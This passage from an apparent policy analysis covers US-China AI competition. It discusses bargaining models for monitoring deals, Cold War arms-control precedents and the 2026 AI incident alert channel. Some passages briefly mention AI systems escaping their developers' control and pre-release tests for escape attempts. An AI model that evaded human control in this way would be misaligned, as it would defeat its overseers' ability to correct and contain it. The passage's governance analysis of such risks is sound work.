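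The workable gap depends on the stakes. If losing lowers the follower's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, the follower would accept at any gap but the leader would never share. If losing lowers it by 6, the workable gap rises from two discoveries to three, because a follower with more to lose gives up only when its chances are worse.

A deal requires the gap between leader and follower to fall within a narrow middle range only when the stakes of the breakthrough are high and ordinary discoveries have moderate value. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind will accept a deal or drop out. If they are worth a great deal, no gap makes a deal possible.

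### Why money may not work

A leader could offer money instead of technology, but its promise to keep paying may not be credible. While the follower stays out of research, the leader pulls further ahead. Suppose the follower could no longer race effectively once the gap reached five. The leader would then stop paying. Foreseeing this, the follower would resume research at a gap of four, so the leader has no reason to pay at three. The same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, so they never make the deal.

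One large payment at the start doesn't help, because the follower could take the money and continue its research. Shared technology avoids both problems by keeping the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. This partly solves Fearon's commitment problem, because the follower can still punish a broken promise and so doesn't have to trust the leader's goodwill.

Money can work in some versions of the model, including some where technology does not. If discoveries are rare, the payments will probably last a long time before the gap becomes too wide, so the follower may accept them. Technology works better than money when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far away.

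### Deals with imperfect monitoring

Stafford and Trager also consider cases where one side can't see whether the other is complying. In one version, the follower can do research in secret, but it has to pay for that research, can't openly use what it finds and may cause an accident that exposes the work. The follower does better to accept the leader's technology and stay out of the race if the breakthrough is far off, or if accidents are likely or severe.

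In another version, the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one on a fixed schedule, whether or not it has made a new one. This can also work, but a run of bad luck can leave the leader with nothing to share, and the follower can't tell bad luck from cheating.

These results weaken the case that any agreement needs perfect inspection. They are least reassuring near the end of a race, because a follower that thinks the breakthrough is close has much more to gain from a secret attempt. Each version also removes monitoring for only one of the two states.

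Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons to states without them. Several states that could have built their own objected, and the final text promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. These states were close enough to a bomb to give the superpowers a reason to make this offer, but most were not so close that they would refuse it.

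The evidence on what the bargain achieved is mixed. Some studies find that states that received civilian help became more likely to pursue weapons, but one of them also finds that joining the treaty made states less likely to start a weapons programme.

Another weakness of the AI version is that open-weight models and distillation already give China much of America's older technology. So America would have to offer something China couldn't otherwise get, such as safety methods, the best chips or access to a withheld model.

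### Chips and minerals as leverage

The United States and China already use scarce goods against each other. Washington has blocked exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022. In April 2025, Beijing began requiring licences for exports of several rare-earth materials, and the shortages threatened factories in the United States and Europe. The two governments then agreed to suspend some of their controls under a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027 (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*).

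The United States and China both kept up the pressure in November 2026. The US Commerce Department announced licensing rules for advanced chips bound for five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, and for data centres that sell large amounts of computing to Chinese clients. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders' meeting on 19 November left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

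Five days later, China extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) adds that the ban on exports to American military users stayed in force. None of these reports links the minerals to AI monitoring, so their use in a monitoring deal is only a possibility.

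Minerals would suit such a deal fairly well. China could renew the supply every few months as long as the United States admitted inspectors, and cut it off if the inspections stopped. The threat is also far less likely than sabotage to start a war, but it would weaken as American firms found other suppliers.

Chips are a riskier payment. The United States could not take them back, so a large shipment would resemble the single payment that fails in Stafford and Trager's model. It would also shorten China's catch-up time and leave less warning of a breakout. Letting Chinese firms rent computing power or use American models remotely would be safer for the United States, because it could withdraw access. For the same reason, China would like that arrangement less.

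China might also doubt that an American offer of chips would last, because disagreement in Washington could reverse it. IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump’s China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026) described an administration divided over restricting China's access to technology, even as it sought cooperation on AI risks.

### One-way monitoring under threat of war

The most extreme bargain combines a threat with a payment. In a scenario by Scher and Thiergart, an American company working with the US government develops AI that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China fears that the system will soon produce superintelligence and threatens war if development continues. The United States lets China check that American AI is advancing slowly, to avoid a war that might become nuclear.

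Monitoring goes mostly one way because China has few chips to inspect. China might also receive the previous generation of American models, or a share of the economic gains. Scher and Thiergart present this as a plausible story, not a forecast.

The United States might accept if it believed the threat and valued avoiding war more than winning. But it would want at least a count of China's chips, because a leader that is moving slowly needs to know whether the follower is catching up. The arrangement would become harder to defend as China's computing power grew. Having given in once, the United States might also expect further demands.

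### A jointly held monopoly

The two states could instead place the most advanced AI under a single organisation that they jointly control. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, call this an International Monopoly and note that many scholars and policymakers preferred a similar solution early in the nuclear era. They argue that it would need less invasive monitoring than limits on national programmes, though it might erode national sovereignty. Inspectors would presumably look for rival projects rather than check the details of many permitted ones.

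Inspections could do much more damage to military AI than to conventional weapons. A state can let inspectors count its shells without losing any, but a digital weapon may become useless once a rival knows about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. A monopoly would require less of states in that respect, because development could continue.

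In another respect, this approach requires more of the leader, which would have to hand over its best technology and give up its chance of winning alone, perhaps permanently. That could appeal to a leader that feared an accident more than it wanted dominance, but a leader confident of a durable lead could expect a monopoly of its own. The follower would worry that the country hosting the computers might seize them. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to tell whether this approach is more feasible than the alternatives.

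### When the follower would refuse

A follower may turn down all these offers if it thinks it can win, or at least keep up. Delaney says one reason China might not bother with sabotage is that it expects to catch up, and that is an equally good reason to reject a deal that requires China to stop its own research. The steady seven-month lag supports that confidence, unless keeping pace depends on copying that the United States could cut off.

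The follower may also object to the terms of the deal. In Stafford and Trager's deal, the leader still reaches the breakthrough first, and the follower receives only older technology. In the table, the deal has a negative value for the follower, which accepts at a gap of two only because racing is worse. A government that believed the leader's breakthrough would end its independence would also need a limit on the leader, and might prefer racing with a poor chance of winning to conceding in exchange for older technology.

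A state with no serious AI programme has no research to give up, so the leader has less reason to pay it. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leader's project or stealing its models. A deal that satisfied the United States and China could therefore leave Russia just as afraid, with fewer peaceful ways to respond.

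## What leading states did with earlier temporary leads

Governments have faced versions of these choices before. In 1921, the United States had the money and shipyards to build the world's strongest navy. Between 1945 and 1972, it several times had a weapon, or a large advantage in weapons, that the Soviet Union could not yet match. In each case, officials argued about monitoring or limits. Many of their forecasts are now public, so we can compare how long they expected a lead to last with how long it did.

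### The atomic monopoly and the Baruch Plan

The United States became the only country with atomic bombs in July 1945. Its intelligence analysts expected the Soviet Union to take years to catch up. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that in October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and that by July 1948 they had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date. The text of the July 1948 estimate, in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gives mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date. Some policymakers expected longer. Paul Nitze, then a senior State Department official, told the interviewer Richard McKinzie that he and his colleagues had thought it might take the Soviets ten or fifteen years.

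In June 1946, less than a year into the monopoly, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for international control to the United Nations. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities, and national governments would need its licence for the rest. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains that Baruch thought this would make verification fairly simple, because merely having a uranium enrichment plant would put a government in violation, and inspectors would not need to work out what the plant was for. Punishment for violations would be automatic. The United States would eliminate its own bombs only once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build one.

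Five days later, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. His draft convention would have banned the production and use of atomic weapons and required states to destroy existing ones within three months. Only the United States had any, and the draft provided no inspectors to check that no state was making more.

Each government rejected the order of steps in the other's plan. The United States would have had to disarm on trust under Gromyko's plan. The Soviet Union, under Baruch's, would have had to open its mines and factories to foreign officials and give up its own programme in return for a promise that the Americans would disarm later. This is Fearon's commitment problem, and both sides had good reason to be suspicious. As the Los Alamos National Laboratory notes, the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb during the talks, using information its spies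 had taken from Los Alamos. Neither government seriously considered a more modest deal, mentioned in a later essay in The New York Review of Books, that would have let the Soviets build bombs but limited the number and use of bombs on both sides.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, ending the American monopoly after four years. Five days earlier, the analysts had repeated their estimate that the Soviets would most likely have a bomb in 1953, which would have made the monopoly last about twice as long.

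American analysts' main mistake was about uranium. The United States controlled nearly all the world's high-grade ore, which was at least 50 per cent uranium, while Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2 per cent. The analysts concluded that the Soviet shortage of good ore would hold up the programme whatever its spies or captured German scientists achieved. Then, in early 1947, a source inside a chemical plant at Bitterfeld in eastern Germany reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of purified calcium a month. Total American production was 3 to 5 tons a year, and calcium that pure had no use except in making uranium metal. The shipments implied that the Soviets could produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts acknowledged the evidence but trusted their geological estimates more, and inferred that the programme was going badly.

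The atomic monopoly did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage even while it lasted. In May 1949, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not by itself defeat the Soviet Union.

### The hydrogen bomb test of 1952

By 1952, the United States was ready to test its first hydrogen device, which turned out to be about 700 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. American leaders did not expect to be the only ones with this weapon for long. In a 1982 article in The New York Review of Books, McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed the decision to develop it. When President Truman met his advisers in January 1950, he asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. They nodded, and he said that the United States therefore had no choice.

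Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, two physicists on a government advisory committee, had already proposed in October 1949 that the United States instead invite other countries to pledge not to develop the weapon. The pledge would need no inspectors, because any country that broke it would eventually have to test its bomb, and others could probably detect the test from outside. American aircraft had picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic test only weeks earlier, although Burr notes in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that a fuller system using several detection methods was not yet in place. Bundy found no sign that anyone presented the idea to Truman as an option.

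It returned in 1952 through a State Department panel on disarmament, which J. Robert Oppenheimer chaired. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record that on 6 May, Vannevar Bush suggested that Washington promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if Moscow promised the same. Bush, who had overseen American military research during the Second World War, offered this as an illustration rather than a firm proposal. John Ferguson, a State Department official, objected that the United States had always insisted on disclosure and verification before any disarmament, and that a deal without inspectors would suggest they were unnecessary.

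The American commitment to strict monitoring had thus become a reason to reject a limit that needed hardly any monitoring. Oppenheimer and Bush also doubted that waiting favoured the United States. Bush thought the American ability to bomb the centre of Soviet power might decline much faster than the Soviet ability to do the same to America.

Other advisers disagreed. Bundy (1952), the panel's executive secretary, enclosed the minutes of its June meeting with *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy*. The minutes conceal the guests' names. One guest, a specialist on the Soviet Union, saw no reason to delay larger weapons because he was sure the Soviets would develop them anyway. Another thought the United States would find it very hard to support atomic disarmament while its military chiefs relied almost entirely on atomic bombs to win a major war.

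The government rejected the panel's advice to postpone the test. Bush took his case to Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, who thought the project had too much momentum to stop. Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense, wanted any papers on the idea destroyed. The State Department was also reluctant to disturb what it considered a favourable diplomatic position on disarmament, according to a comment printed alongside Lay (1952), in *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons*. Washington never put the proposal to Moscow, so nobody knows whether Stalin would have accepted it.

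The United States tested its thermonuclear device on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear bomb nine months later, and a two-stage design comparable to the American one in November 1955. The lead lasted nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test counts as catching up.

The strongest argument for refusing was that a Soviet breakout would have left the United States helpless. Lewis Strauss, of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought that a country that waited for a Soviet test before starting work might never catch up. The physicist Herbert York later compared the two programmes and concluded that the United States would have had plenty of time. Even if the Americans had done nothing until the Soviets tested a thermonuclear bomb, their far larger stock of ordinary atomic bombs would have protected them while they built their own. Bundy accepted York's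 technical argument but thought no president could have survived the accusation of letting the Soviets get ahead. A mutual pledge would have reduced that political risk but not removed it.

Testing could also help a rival catch up. Bush and Oppenheimer worried that the Soviets would learn a great deal from the fallout. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, fallout could give away the design, since the British learned the key to the hydrogen bomb from debris of the 1955 Soviet test. But Soviet scientists later said they had learned nothing useful from the debris of the 1952 American test.

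The United States considered a moratorium on tests again in 1954, after both it and the Soviet Union had tested thermonuclear weapons. The Defense Department opposed the idea in a report to the National Security Council. Merchant (1954) reported in a memorandum that the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, had become doubtful too, partly because he thought a moratorium might handicap the United States in missiles. From 1958, the two countries and Britain negotiated over a ban on all tests but could not agree on international inspection, as documents in the National Security Archive show. In 1963, they banned tests everywhere except underground. Each could monitor that ban from outside the others' territory, as Fermi and Rabi had suggested in 1949.

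### Open Skies

In July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph them. The United States was far ahead. It had more than two thousand nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had a few hundred at most, and it had many more bombers that could reach the other's territory. A panel of scientists under James Killian had advised Eisenhower that February that the American advantage would increase for a few years and then, perhaps within a decade, give way to a stalemate in which an attack by either country would destroy both.

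The offer covered only observation, and the United States would have learned far more from the flights than the Soviet Union would have. Anyone could learn a great deal about American bases and factories from newspapers, maps and congressional hearings, whereas Western governments knew very little about the Soviet interior. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called the proposal an espionage plot. Photographs would also have revealed how few long-range bombers the Soviet Union had. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, in which monitoring reassures one side by exposing the other.

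Despite the refusal, the United States was soon photographing Soviet territory. Eisenhower had already approved the U-2, a spy plane that began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956, and American satellites returned their first photographs in August 1960. By then, Soviet secrecy had led American analysts to predict several hundred Soviet heavy bombers, far more than the Soviet Union ever built, and the United States had expanded its own forces in response.

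The American lead in numbers lasted until about 1970, when the Soviet Union caught up in land-based long-range missiles. The stalemate the Killian panel predicted came sooner, because by the mid-1960s Soviet forces could probably have devastated the United States even after an American attack. An advantage can therefore stop being usable years before the rival matches it, as the panel had foreseen reasonably well.

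### Multiple warheads

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. The United States first tested such missiles in August 1968 and deployed them in June 1970, during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union. American officials disagreed about how long the American monopoly on MIRVs would last. In 1969 the Defense Department suggested that the triple warhead on a large Soviet missile might already amount to a MIRV, but the CIA doubted it.

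In April 1970, the United States offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs if the Soviet Union would accept inspectors on its territory. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but allow testing, without inspectors. Each proposal favored the country that made it. The American proposal would have stopped the Soviets before they had tested a MIRV, while the Americans kept what they had learned from their own tests. The Soviet proposal would have let the Soviets learn from tests too, but outsiders could not have verified its ban on production.

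A ban on flight tests alone would have been fairly easy to monitor, since radar could follow the warheads as they separated and no military would have relied on a system it had never tested. The Senate voted 72 to 6 that month to urge both countries to suspend the deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons. But the American military wanted MIRVs as a cheap way to get more warheads past Soviet defences, and Washington kept demanding inspectors. The 1972 agreements did not restrict MIRVs.

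The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973 and was deploying them by 1975, so the American lead lasted about five years. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads each. By the late 1970s, American officials feared that these warheads could destroy most American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. Henry Kissinger, who had directed policy on the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about what a world with MIRVs would be like. The two countries agreed to limit the number of missiles with MIRVs in November 1974, after the Soviets had finished developing their own.

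At first, states could have stopped both the hydrogen bomb and the MIRV by agreeing not to test them, and rivals could have checked this from a distance. Once both sides had tested a weapon, verifying an agreement meant counting weapons, which was much harder. In both cases, the United States was ahead while a test ban could still have stopped the weapon, and it went on testing.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

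The United States accepted limits on its strongest weapons at the Washington conference of 1921–22. Britain still had the world's largest navy, but the United States had begun a huge shipbuilding programme in 1916 that, if completed, would let its fleet match or overtake Britain's by the mid-1920s. Britain was deeply in debt after the First World War, and Japan's economy was much smaller, so neither could have kept up for long. How long an American lead would last depended largely on Congress, which was increasingly unwilling to pay for one.

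On the first day of the conference, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, including 15 under construction, if Britain and Japan made comparable cuts. The treaty that followed allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of such ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The parties had to notify each other when they began and completed replacement ships, and could check the rest without inspectors.

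The leader and the followers all accepted, though Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage instead of 60. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for less. This monitoring, which no agreement provided for, helped the United States get better terms.

The limits on battleships held until the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it would leave. Competition moved to cruisers, which the treaty restricted in size but not in number, until a 1930 treaty limited their number too. Some countries also built cruisers heavier than the rules allowed, and foreign observers found the excess weight harder to detect than an extra ship.

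Under the treaty, the United States gave up ships but kept the shipyards, steel mills and money that had made its threat to outbuild everyone credible. It refrained from using this advantage for fifteen years, but when the limits ended it could still build much faster than Japan, and during the Second World War it did.

### The ABM Treaty and SALT I

On 26 May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country's defences against long-range missiles to two sites with 100 interceptors each. An interim agreement, usually called SALT I, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

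The United States had already lost its lead in launchers. It had stopped adding land-based missiles in 1967, at 1,054, while the Soviet Union kept building and had around 1,600 in service or under construction by 1972. American negotiators expected the Soviet number to keep rising, so a freeze limited the Soviet Union more than the United States. The United States still had about twice as many warheads on its long-range weapons and was about to add many more with MIRVs.

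In missile defence, the Soviets had interceptors around Moscow, but the Americans probably had better technology. This advantage had limited value, because an attacker could overwhelm a defence by adding warheads, usually for less money. The American system was also unpopular, and in August 1969 the Senate approved it only on the vice-president's casting vote.

The agreements relied on monitoring from outside, by satellites and other means. Both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them, and they set up a joint commission to discuss suspicious activity. The Soviet Union, which had refused the flights Eisenhower proposed in 1955, now accepted photographs of its territory from space. It could no longer prevent them, and it had satellites of its own.

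The monitoring caught a violation in 1983, when American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The radar would have taken years to complete and would not have provided a missile defence by itself, so the United States had time to argue about it. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. Both countries kept to the launcher limits after those limits expired in 1977, and the ABM Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

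### Do leaders accept monitoring only near parity?

| Case | The leader's position | How long the leader expected its lead to last | Monitoring proposed | Result | How long the lead lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Monopoly | Until 1950–53 | International ownership and inspection | Soviet Union refused, and the United States refused a ban without inspectors | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb test, 1952 | About to test first | Not long | Detection of tests from outside | United States refused to delay its test or propose a ban | 9 months to 3 years |
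| Open Skies, 1955 | Far more weapons and bombers | Perhaps a decade before stalemate | Photographic flights | Soviet Union refused | About 15 years in numbers |
| MIRVs, 1970–72 | Deploying first | Officials disagreed | Inspectors in the American proposal, none in the Soviet one | No agreement | About 5 years |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Level with Britain, but able to outbuild everyone | As long as Congress would pay | Notification and ordinary observation | Accepted | Ability to outbuild Japan survived the treaty |
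| ABM Treaty and SALT I, 1972 | Behind in launchers, ahead in warheads and probably in missile defence | Lead in launchers already over | Satellites | Accepted | Not applicable to launchers |

States with a large lead have been willing to monitor their rivals and even to accept monitoring in return, but much less willing to stop work on the weapon that put them ahead. The United States offered extensive monitoring in 1946 and 1955, when it was far ahead, and the Soviet Union refused. Neither offer would have required the United States to give up its lead at once. The 1946 Baruch Plan would have let it keep its bombs until every other country had been ruled out as a competitor, and the 1955 Open Skies proposal would not have limited any weapons.

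The cases better fit a narrower claim that leaders accept a limit on a weapon only when they are near parity in it or doubt that their advantage is worth using. The best evidence comes from the 1972 agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. These limited launchers, where the United States had no lead left, and missile defences, where it doubted the value of its lead, but not MIRVs, where it had a lead that it valued. The governments, talks and satellites were the same for all three weapons, so comparing them avoids most of the differences between periods. Ease of monitoring may also explain part of the result, because launchers were easier to count from space than the warheads inside each missile.

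The United States would not delay its first hydrogen bomb test in 1952, when it was about to move ahead, but it agreed to a partial test ban in 1963, when the Soviet Union also had the weapon. In both years, countries could detect large atmospheric tests from outside the country doing the testing. The United States still had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union in 1963, so it did not need parity in numbers to agree. Other things had also changed by then, including the Cuban missile crisis and public alarm about fallout, and the treaty let both countries keep testing underground.

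The cases are harder to reconcile with the idea that a leader refuses because it expects a durable lead. In 1946, Washington proposed international control even though American analysts expected the monopoly to last for years. In 1952, officials expected the Soviets to follow soon but still would not wait, mainly because they assumed that the Soviets would go ahead despite any promise to stop. They therefore put a low value on restraint, which made their refusal threshold low enough that even a small chance of gaining from the race justified refusing. Persuading a leader that its lead will fade may achieve little unless it also believes that its rival would stop.

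Six cases are too few to establish any of this firmly. If two acceptances fell at random among six cases, they would land on the two nearest to parity one time in fifteen. That seems like fairly good evidence only if the Washington treaty counts as a case of parity. If America's ability to outbuild everyone counts as a large lead, only one case near parity remains, and it would be among the acceptances by chance one time in three.

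The cases are not independent either. The United States was the leader in all six and the Soviet Union its main rival in five, and many officials took part in more than one. Neither of the accepted agreements needed inspectors, so they might have succeeded because monitoring was easy rather than because the two sides were nearly equal. The refusals of 1952 and 1970 show that easy monitoring was not enough, but they do not show that parity would have been enough without easy monitoring.

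### Where AI differs from ships and missiles

The 1952 proposal depended on hydrogen bomb tests being impossible to hide, because their debris crossed borders. MIRVs also had to be flight-tested, which other states could observe. But a company can use a single building to train a new AI system and test whether it can do AI research, and nothing that reaches the outside would identify the result. If two governments agreed not to develop a particular capability, they would have no comparable way to detect a violation.

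Parity is also harder to recognise in AI than it was in missiles. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's launchers and decide that an agreement was fair. Public measurements of the AI gap leave out unreleased models, so the United States and China could be close enough for an agreement without knowing it.

York's argument that the United States could safely have waited for a Soviet hydrogen bomb test is also weaker when applied to AI. Unlike a hydrogen bomb, an AI system might help its owner design the next one, so a state that waited could fall too far behind to catch up.

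Earlier leaders had a financial reason to accept limits. Battleships and missile defences were expensive and earned nothing, so Hughes and Nixon could offer taxpayers a saving. Frontier AI, by contrast, brings in revenue, and private investors pay for most of it. A government that limited AI would have to persuade companies and their shareholders to give up profits, so the Washington treaty is an optimistic precedent. But a government that fears losing control of AI has a reason to stop that Hughes lacked, since American leaders in 1922 had no such fear about their unfinished battleships.

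American analysts overestimated how long the atomic monopoly would last, partly because they could measure the shortage of uranium ore but not what the Soviets were doing about it. This lesson may transfer more directly to AI, since advanced chips now play a similar part in forecasts of Chinese progress. Chips are a real constraint, as high-grade ore was, but Soviet engineers learned to work with poor ore, and Chinese engineers have learned to do a great deal with fewer chips. A leader that forecasts its rival's progress mainly from the supply of one scarce input is likely to overestimate how long its lead will last and how much time it has to negotiate.

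## The alert channel between the United States and China

The United States and China have so far agreed only to notification, the weakest form of warning. Their governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. A few weeks later, Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, proposed something close to the present arrangement. The two governments then had no further official conversation about AI for more than two years, a gap that a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, called remarkable.

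### From Beijing to Shenzhen

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers new boards for trade and investment, 200 Boeing aircraft and farm exports, but does not mention AI. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to new talks on AI safety but had announced few details. Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reported that the leaders had discussed a dialogue in May but had not formalised it.

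On 20 September, after meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed the alert channel, a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work. The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI and does not mention the proposal.

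Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments accepted it. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the White House on 25 September and the Chinese State Council on 26 September. Each announces a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the State Council still wrote "AI". The White House expected the next round of the dialogue "by" November and the State Council "in" November.

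The two sides also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary listed neither subject. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would call for an alert, or what either side should do after receiving one.

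Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they agreed differ. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump told NBC that they favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports neither agreement. In it, Xi calls for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and says AI should always remain under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an "action plan" for the overall relationship.

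If Bessent's account is right, the military agreement is the most substantial result of the Shenzhen meeting. It goes further than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving an operation once, and nobody has proposed a way to check compliance.

There is less public evidence of the dialogue planned for November. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for it, and neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's interview attributes any result to it. Officials may have met quietly or treated the Shenzhen talks as the November round. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

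| Subject | Position in public statements |
|---|---|
| Serious AI incidents | Both governments agreed to set up a channel |
| Risks and benefits of AI | Both agreed to hold a dialogue |
| Methods of testing models before release | Bessent expected an exchange, and China's summary did not list one |
| Human control of military decisions | Bessent reported an agreement, and Xinhua reported only a general call by Xi for human control |
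| How capable each side's models are | Nothing announced |
| Inspections | Nothing announced |
| Limits on computing power or development | Nothing announced |
| Alert thresholds and what follows an alert | Unspecified in mid-November |

Even an exchange of testing methods would reveal little about how far one country leads the other in AI. A laboratory can explain how it tests whether a model will try to escape human control without disclosing how its newest model scored.

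### Three Cold War agreements

Officials and journalists often compare the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline was a teletype link for emergencies, and it obliged neither side to send anything. Two later agreements required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other of specific events. In 1971, they promised to report certain nuclear accidents and false alarms at once, and in 1988, they promised at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range land-based or submarine-launched ballistic missile.

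| Agreement | What calls for a message | Can the other side notice a missing message? | What the sender must do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Whatever a leader considers an emergency | No message is owed | Nothing |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Unexplained nuclear incidents or warning signals that could lead to war, and some planned missile launches | Sometimes | Try to make the weapon harmless or destroy it |
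| Launch notification, 1988 | Every planned launch of a long-range ballistic missile | Yes, by satellite and radar | Nothing |
| AI channel, 2026 | A serious AI incident, not publicly defined | Only if the incident becomes visible outside | Unspecified |

The AI channel most resembles the 1971 agreement, because both deal with accidents and let the sender judge how serious an accident is. But the 1971 agreement is more specific, since it lists the kinds of event that matter and requires the country whose weapon is involved to act. An equivalent rule for AI might require a government to shut down a system that had escaped its developer's control and to tell the other side how to recognise it.

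The 1988 agreement would be a better model for a state worried about a breakout. Nobody has to judge whether a missile launch is serious enough to report, and a government that failed to announce one would expect the other side to detect it. The nearest equivalent for AI would be advance notice of every training run above a fixed size. A follower would learn something about the leader's progress from these notices, but no satellite could detect a run the leader did not announce.

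Notification agreements can also outlast agreements on limits. When Russia suspended its participation in New START, the treaty limiting nuclear forces, in 2023, it said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. Russia gave up almost nothing by sending the notices, and they reduced the chance that somebody would mistake a test for an attack.

Alerts depend on people who are ready to send and receive them. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987 and which keep a line open around the clock. Washington and Beijing have a poorer record. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February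 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, so better equipment would not have helped.

If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the United States or China might have only minutes to judge whether the other was behind it, according to Baptista and Chen (2026) in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, says that without shared criteria for what deserves an alert and how to respond to one, a government could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

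### Why the leader can accept it

The refusal threshold does not apply to this channel, because a leader that reports accidents can keep racing. With Gan's payoffs, a one-point cut in the chance of catastrophe is worth more to the leader than a two-point increase in its chance of winning. This is true whether the leader thinks its lead will last or fade, though a leader that expects to win gains slightly more from the cut because it has more to lose from an accident.

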